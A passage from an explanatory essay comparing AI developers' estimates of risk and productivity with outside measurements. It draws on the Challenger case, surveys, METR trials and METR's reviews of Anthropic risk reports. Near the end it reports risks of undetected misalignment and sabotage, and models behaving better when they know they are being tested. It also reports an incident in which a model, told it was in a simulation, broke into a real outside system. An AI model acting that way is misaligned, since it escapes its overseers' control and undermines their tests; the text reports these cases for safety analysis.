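The engineers were much closer to the truth than the managers, but they were probably too optimistic about the early flights. A news story reposted on the space history website collectSPACE describes a later NASA analysis that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's final flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk later fell almost tenfold, mostly after the two accidents had made the causes obvious. These figures come from a model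 that used 30 years of flight experience, which the engineers of 1986 did not have.

The managers had evidence that should have worried them. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, about 1 in 25, had failed. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

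Officials also treated near misses as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas eroded a rubber seal in one of the boosters to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. They called this a safety factor of three, although the designers never intended the seals to erode at all. A failed seal later destroyed Challenger. An AI company could make a similar mistake if a model got past one safeguard, a second one stopped it, and the staff found that reassuring.

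The engineers worked more closely with the shuttle than the managers did and were more worried about it, so working closely with a technology does not always make people optimistic. But the pattern is less clear in the four estimates Feynman collected of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |
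| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers knew the shuttle's main engines as well as anyone, but they had also built them, and their company sold them. Their estimate of the risk was at least 100 times lower than the independent engineer's. No main engine ever caused the loss of a shuttle, but that doesn't prove their estimate right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there would have been about a 26% chance of flying 135 times without such a loss.

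Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have given the figure of 1 in 100,000 to reassure the government and protect the agency's funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. If the first explanation is right, the figure was not their judgment of the risk, and teaching them about bias would not have changed what they told the government.

The staff of an AI company may be divided in the same way. An engineer who has spent weeks reading a model's worst failures may worry more than an executive who has read a two-page summary of the tests. But an engineer who built the model may be in a position more like Rocketdyne's than like that of NASA's own engineers.

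### AI experts and the public

The usual gap between experts and the public also appears in AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| View | AI experts | Public |
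|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about weaker human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

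The experts were much more enthusiastic than the public, but they were just as worried about bias and inaccurate information. These are well-documented faults in AI systems, and experts run into them at work. They were less worried than the public about jobs and human connection, which depend more on how society responds to AI. In both surveys, more than half of respondents were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

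Gender accounts for only a small part of the difference in enthusiasm between the experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure for experts was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Female experts were also more positive than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

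Pew's experts are a poor stand-in for the developers of the most advanced systems. Some of the conferences they were drawn from were about ethics, policy or business, and the results represent only the people who chose to answer. Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

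Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge the risks and benefits of 71 things that AI might do or cause. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. In their overall opinions, the experts gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it about half as much. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree about how dangerous an AI system was and still disagree about whether it was a good idea.

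Optimism about AI can coexist with serious worry. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Most thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI has advanced greatly since then, so the figures may well be different now. The survey shows that people who work in AI can still give high estimates of its dangers, although they were judging the whole field rather than a model they had built themselves.

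### The risks that developers write down

Developers can also describe the risks of their own models in model cards, which are documents about a model and its limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Only 14% of the cards had a section related to risk, and most of those sections were empty. In nearly 53,000 cases, the developer had left the website's template unchanged. About 2% of all the cards described an actual risk.

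Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from those cards and sort them into seven categories. They checked samples of its output by hand, then compared the mentions with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI.

| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
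| Errors, failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The first two categories made up about 81% of developers' mentions but only half of the recorded incidents. Developers most underrepresented malicious use, which includes fraud, scams and disinformation. For example, the card for one video-generating model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces" but did not mention that somebody might use them to cheat people. Academic researchers did better, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks in their published lists.

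Developers wrote mostly about their models' own faults and neglected what other people might do with the models. If fondness were the main cause, they should have played down those faults. A simpler explanation is that developers notice what their tests can detect. A test can show that a model gets more names wrong in one language than another, but not that a criminal will use it to impersonate somebody's daughter. Fondness or laziness might also have contributed to the empty sections. Many people who adapt an existing model probably assume that its original card covers the risks.

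The percentages show which risks developers mentioned, not how likely they thought them. The maker of a small model that sorts film reviews, for example, has no reason to discuss fraud. Some of the incidents also happened before the developers wrote their cards, so the comparison does not test their forecasts. News outlets favor dramatic cases. Because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, a few widely copied cards had a large influence on the totals. The largest AI companies publish much longer documents, in which malicious use is a central subject.

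### Four explanations for a gap

When people who work in a field see less danger in it than outsiders do, there are at least four possible reasons:

- **Feeling.** They like the technology, and this makes it seem safer.
- **Money.** Their income depends on it, so they have a reason to believe, or at least to say, that it is safe.
- **Self-selection.** People who already thought it safe were more likely to enter the field.
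- **Better knowledge.** They understand it better than outsiders do, and it really is safer than outsiders think.

Experts at AI companies have more confidence in the companies than experts at universities do. Employees may like their work, own shares, have applied for the job because they trusted the company, or know about safety measures that outsiders have not seen, and any of these could explain the difference.

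The explanations lead to different predictions. If feeling is responsible, the gap should be widest on vague questions, where liking a technology has the most influence, and unpaid enthusiasts should show it too. If money is responsible, the gap should be widest where bad news would hurt the employer. The American toxicologists' answers about cancer in animals fit that prediction, but the British ratings of suntanning do not. Those ratings fit self-selection better, because people who are generally relaxed about risk should also be relaxed about hazards unrelated to their job. If better knowledge is responsible, insiders should sometimes be more worried than outsiders, as the nanotechnology researchers were about health and pollution.

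A made-up example shows why current surveys cannot separate the four explanations. Suppose employees of AI companies put the chance of some serious misuse next year at 4% on average, while university researchers put it at 8%. The table shows what estimates a typical employee might have given at different times under each explanation, if the actual risk stayed the same.

| Explanation | As a student | After two years at the company | After moving to a university |
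|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | 8% | 4% | 4%, rising if the attachment fades |
| Money | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Self-selection | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Better knowledge | 8% | 4% | 4% |

The surveys of toxicologists, nuclear scientists and AI experts described here all questioned each person only once, so they show only the middle column of figures, which is the same in every row. The explanations can also combine. Worried employees may also resign, which would make the remaining staff look more relaxed even if nobody's opinion had changed.

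Tracking people from university into their jobs would help researchers identify the effects of self-selection and money. It would not reliably distinguish knowledge from lasting fondness for the model, since either could keep someone's estimate at 4% after they left. To tell those two apart, researchers would need predictions they could check, such as how often a model will carry out harmful requests. Employees who know more should predict this more accurately than outsiders, while those who are merely fond of the model should predict too few failures.

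## AI developers' estimates of AI's abilities checked against measurement

Many developers estimate how much faster AI lets people work. Researchers have checked this simpler kind of estimate, though nobody can yet check developers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. The size of this speedup matters for safety because OpenAI and Anthropic both treat AI that greatly speeds up AI research as a danger. If models help build better models quickly enough, safeguards may not keep up.

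### Sixteen programmers in 2025

The best-known check is a trial by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks. The programmers used AI tools but did not build them. The tools dated from February to June 2025 and were mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Far better models have since replaced those, so the trial no longer measures what current AI can do, but it is still valuable because it compared what people believed about AI with what happened.

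The programmers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. They allowed it on 136 tasks and forbade it on 110. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any AI tool or none. Listing the tasks first kept the comparison fair, because AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into more pieces without getting more done.

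| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterward | 20% less |
| 34 experts in economics | 39% less |
| 54 experts in machine learning | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers thought afterward that it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but even at the low end AI slowed the programmers down when they believed it had sped them up.

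The developers' predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both for tasks with AI and for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is harder to see because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

The outside experts were even further off, although the researchers offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies, but the economists, who were mostly academics, made almost the same error, so pride in having built the technology can't be the main reason for it. More likely, the experts were influenced by the large gains found in earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks and by AI models' impressive benchmark scores.

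Screen recordings showed that programmers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think overoptimism contributed to the slowdown, since the programmers could have stopped using the AI but kept going because they expected it to help. They also blame the size of the projects and the programmers' deep knowledge of them, which left less for AI to add. A programmer starting a small new project might have gained time even in 2025.

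### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers relied on agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and a growing number refused to join because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, and another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

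With AI, returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believed the true gains were probably larger but called its data "only very weak evidence" of their size.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, reducing the total from 20 hours to 13, a saving of 35%. If the programmer doesn't submit those four tasks, to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial will find a saving of only 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that are submitted.

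METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven some developers away. Other developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. The developers' reluctance to work without AI does not prove that it made them much faster. Programmers in the first trial also tended to keep using Cursor, and some of them found that working with AI took less effort.

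### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, doctoral students and company founders. It asked them to estimate their gains from AI in speed and in value. A speed gain of 3 means that the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI, and a value gain of 3 means that a person's work is worth three times as much to the team. For one of the value questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

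The median reported speed gain was 3, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. The two kinds of gain can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on the main project, which AI does not speed up. In the other 10 hours, the researcher uses AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours without it but are worth as much as 30 hours on the main project. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3. It is worth as much as 60 hours on the main project, a value gain of 1.5.

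METR had no measurements of these people's work, so it could not say how accurate their answers were. It looked closely at seven people who reported value gains of at least 10 on two or more questions. Two of them had public work METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

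METR's own employees reported smaller value gains from AI than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. AI may also be less useful for their work. METR leans slightly toward the explanation that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate. If that is right, showing developers their own past mistakes could be an easy way to improve their judgment, but nobody has tested this by giving the feedback to some developers and not others.

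### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's employees build the models as well as use them, so their estimates are closer to the judgments that affect safety decisions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, included a survey of fewer than 20 heavy users at the company. The median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, and a few very high answers raised the mean to more than triple. METR (2026) was unimpressed by another survey, of 16 people, that Anthropic used to help decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

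In April 2026, Anthropic polled about 130 employees on Claude Mythos Preview, and the typical reported productivity gain was about fourfold. Anthropic still concluded that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its policy. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes both figures. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that Anthropic had not published the question, so outsiders could not tell what "fourfold" meant. It might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Or it might be the much stronger claim that AI was as useful as having everyone at the company think, write, program and hold meetings at four times their normal speed. Redwood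 thought the stronger claim very unlikely and estimated that AI was as useful as having everyone work at about 1.55 times normal speed.

Redwood also thought that doubling progress would take far less than a fortyfold gain. In its rough model, research speed is proportional to labor raised to the power 0.55 times computing power raised to the power 0.45. If staff work four times as fast with the same computers, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The model attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

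Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, then under a standard economic model their useful output rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to around 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code than people do and because people now write a lot of code that is barely useful. METR staff, for example, had built a tool to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa added that programming with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs. His estimate of 2.5 is well below fourfold but well above Redwood's.

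Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so changes in the workforce do not fully explain the rise in output per person. But checking the output has become a burden. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

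### How fast Anthropic was really moving

In August 2026, METR staff began an 11-week study inside Anthropic, at the company's invitation. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

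METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, which began in March 2024. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

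The case for a doubling is stronger than the published data alone indicate, but outsiders can't see all of it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

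For progress to double, staff must work more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's result to estimate how much more AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if it matters as much as labor, their labor must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace for months takes a still larger gain, perhaps tenfold.

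By then, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is the best evidence that developers' estimates are less inflated than the programmers' were in 2025, but that conclusion depends heavily on how researchers convert one kind of gain into another.

| Who made the estimate | Speedup of staff that would double AI progress |
|---|---|
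| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, in April 2026 | About 40 times |

By Cotra's estimate, the staff's twelvefold figure is about right. By Redwood's, the staff thought they were more than twice as fast as they actually were, though Redwood's model ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Anthropic's conversion looks hardest to defend. It implies that a twelvefold gain would fall far short of doubling the company's progress, yet METR found that progress had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. However, the three figures may not all refer to the same kind of gain, since Anthropic did not say exactly what it had asked its employees.

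### Counting finished tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried to measure how often its agents finish the work researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the method in September, and the company updated the results in November. An AI system reads records of researchers' sessions with agents and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures for tasks agents finished without human help.

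| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. A researcher who mostly monitors training runs could honestly rate the agents much higher than a colleague who writes that code.

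These figures don't require anyone to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, which is the hardest part of a self-report. But they don't measure speed. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher spends one hour checking whether the agent succeeded, then starts again from scratch if it failed. At a success rate of 23%, a task takes 3.3 hours on average, so using the agent wastes time. At 46%, it takes 2.6 hours, a saving of 13%. An agent can therefore finish a lot of work on its own and still slow its user down, which may be part of what slowed the programmers in 2025.

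OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its success rates were too high if more of those tasks were failures than successes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and the tasks have been getting longer and more complex, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI did not ask researchers to predict the success rates, so the results can't show whether its staff overrate their agents.

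### Why people misjudge the gain

People overestimate how much AI helps them partly because they confuse speed with value. Someone who builds a dashboard in ten minutes with AI compares that with the two days it would have taken by hand, and forgets that nobody would have built it without AI. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees may be answering surveys this way. The more work people do only because AI has made it quick, the bigger this error should become.

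People may also think a job went faster because it felt easier. Waiting for an agent while reading email is less tiring than an hour of hard thinking, even if the job takes longer. Becker and colleagues considered whether programmers had knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier, but found the evidence unclear. That would explain why they kept using AI, but not why they believed they had been faster.

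Some of the problems fall on other people or appear later. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, describes data on 22,000 programmers from the software company Faros AI. In those data, individual programmers kept their gains, but review time, bugs and failures grew several times faster than those gains did. A programmer who finishes early may never connect the time saved with the time a colleague later spends finding a mistake. Overlooking this later work can't explain the whole error in the 2025 trial, though, because METR counted the time that programmers spent on corrections after review.

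These studies found that people misjudged AI's effect, but none measured awe, excitement or pride, so they don't show that those feelings caused the errors. Someone with no feelings about AI could have made the same mistakes. The economists' forecasts suggest that expectations alone can produce a large error. To test whether excitement adds to it, researchers could ask programmers before each task how excited they feel about a tool, then check whether the most excited ones overestimate their time savings more than the others do.

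### Which way the error pushes a risk judgment

Amazement could raise a developer's estimate of AI risk, and so does overestimating how much AI speeds up research, because the speedup is itself the danger. A developer who thinks a model makes research four times as fast, when the true figure is 1.5, will believe dangerously fast progress is closer than it is.

Overestimates by developers do not always change the final verdict, however. Anthropic's employees may have overrated their productivity in April, but the company would have expected progress to double only if productivity had risen fortyfold. Even badly inflated reports would have fallen short of that, so the verdict depended more on how the company converted productivity into progress than on any plausible exaggeration by the staff.

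People, including outsiders, can also underestimate AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Anyone who had learned from the 2025 trial to discount every enthusiastic report would have made the same mistake, and would have worried too little about the risks of accelerating AI progress.

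Small errors in estimating AI's abilities matter most near a threshold. Anthropic stated in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

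Overrating AI's abilities makes AI research seem dangerously fast, but it also leads developers to underestimate the danger from AI's mistakes. A developer who overrates an agent may let it write security software or monitor other models for misbehavior with too little checking, and would then think those safeguards are more reliable than they are.

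## Company risk reports compared with outside reviews

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not show this.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic assessed four dangers in the report. It rated two of them, sabotage by AI models and help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible." It rated help with novel weapons as "low," with substantial uncertainty. The fourth danger was that AI could automate research and speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that an AI with dangerous goals of its own could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this "very low," the lowest of the four.

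Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the automated tests that might have settled this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail because Anthropic had shared the questions privately.

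The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," and five gave other answers. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify their answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

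But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." That may be true, but the company had still counted a missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It wrote an updated version without that complaint because it expected Anthropic to correct the count.

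### What METR objected to

METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem would have made it disagree with Anthropic's conclusion, and it found none.

| Problem with the survey | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic reported a missing answer as a no | Significant |
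| Anthropic questioned again only those who had given higher answers | Minor |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

The survey's wording made its purpose obvious. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's system of safeguards). The introduction described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4," and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see." METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it did not object to telling people what a survey is for.

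Staff judgments of a model could err in either direction. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, and employees who made the same mistake would rate Opus 4.6 too highly. But METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might achieve with better tools. Such people could easily underestimate it.

Questioning only the five who gave higher answers can bias the result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose that four of the 16 actually think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that each person has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will say yes at first (3.2 of the four and 2.4 of the 12). If the company then questions everyone who said yes and clears up every misunderstanding, the count falls to 3.2. An average of 0.8 people said no by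 mistake, and they get no chance to correct their answers. The follow-up still brings the count closer to the true figure of four in this example, but it can only lower the count. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also found two gaps in the argument around the survey. First, Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for every other field, assuming that AI would automate AI research before it could automate fields such as dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. Second, AI could make research dangerously fast without replacing anybody. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

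### What zero out of 16 means

Even if a perfect survey found that none of 16 employees thought the model met the threshold, up to about 17% of comparable employees could still think it did, by the usual 95% standard. If the share were 17%, the chance that 16 people picked at random would include none of them is 0.83 to the 16th power, or about 5%. The table gives this upper limit for other ways of counting the answers.

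| How to count the answers | Share who thought the threshold might be met | 95% upper limit for comparable staff |
|---|---|---|
| None of 16, as Anthropic reported | 0% | 17% |
| None of the 15 who answered directly | 0% | 18% |
| One of 16, if the missing answer was a yes | 6% | 26% |
| Five of 16, before the follow-up | 31% | 55% |

These limits assume a random sample of people who answered independently. They would be less reliable if Anthropic had picked people who worked together or who were unusually heavy users of the model.

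The percentages in the table are the shares of people who hold an opinion, not the probability of harm or even the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. If all 16 employees privately put the chance of replacement at 40%, they would all tick the lowest box, and Anthropic could correctly report that nobody thought the model likely to meet the threshold. The result would be the same if all 16 put the chance at 0.1%.

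An AI that could replace a researcher would cause a catastrophe only if it also sped up research dangerously and something then went badly wrong. The overall risk could therefore be very low even if the chance of replacement were 40%, but showing that would require an argument about those later steps, which the survey did not address.

Anthropic also made a stronger claim in the report's summary, where it called Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" research, than in the passage METR examined, where it said only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. The survey gives little support to "far from" because it could not distinguish a 1% chance within three months from a 49% chance.

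### Why METR agreed anyway

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It also considered its own tests of how long a task the model could complete, and the months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results, examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this material helpful but still thought it needed the outside evidence.

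Part of METR's advantage was time. Anthropic had already described the survey in the system card for Opus 4.6 when METR began its official review on March 6, and METR finished on April 27. Months of uneventful public use are good evidence that a model was safe to release, but a developer deciding whether to release it doesn't have that evidence yet and has to rely on tests, or on people's opinions when the tests are too easy.

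The agreement is also weak evidence of how good Anthropic's judgment was. If 19 of 20 models pose very low risk, a company that always answers "very low" is right 95% of the time without looking at any evidence. To find out whether a company can recognize a dangerous model, outsiders need to see how it judges harder cases.

### The August report

Anthropic's second report, from August 2026, covered models up to mid-July. In it, the company raised its rating for the first danger, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low," though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low." METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic had also judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be "very low but not negligible." The company had therefore kept the same wording from Opus 4 to the much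 more capable Opus 4.6 before raising its rating.

One step in the new argument was that the models were "very unlikely" to have undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning dangerous aims across many situations. Anthropic gave four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of how those models behaved. It thought each reason alone made hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

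Several modest reasons to think a model is safe can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose the odds that a model is misaligned start out even, and each reason divides them by three. Four independent reasons would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four depend on the same assumption and so amount to one reason, the odds would be 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Anthropic's reasons may well overlap. For instance, if models behave better when they know they are being tested, both the company's experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones would be less reassuring. The company listed that awareness among its limitations.

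In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether the report's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether that evidence was complete.

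According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had listed these filters among its main protections in February, when it rated the risk "very low but not negligible," so that rating seems to have relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. METR's February review did not cover the sections on weapons, so it could not have caught the mistake.

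Anthropic was also unaware of a relevant incident when it wrote the February report. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Its testers had told it that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in the summer and found three other incidents, but missed this one. That search had left out some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The gap in the first search is enough to explain the delay, without assuming that staff wanted good news or felt affection for the model.

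### Just under twice as fast

By August, Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of the risk from automated research, which it rated "low." Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether "low" was a higher rating than in February, when Anthropic used "very low" in its summary and "low for the time being" in the argument itself. ai.rud.is treats the rating as unchanged.

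The central question was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Cotra explains that the threshold in the company's July policy is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI instead of, for example, more computing power.

The table shows how Anthropic and METR staff described the situation over about three months.

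| When | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August, publicly | Anthropic | Research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August, privately | Anthropic | Probably just under twice as fast, plausibly more |
| Late September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November, to investors | Anthropic | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
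| November 6 | Cotra, who had not seen the private evidence | The company appears to have crossed it already |

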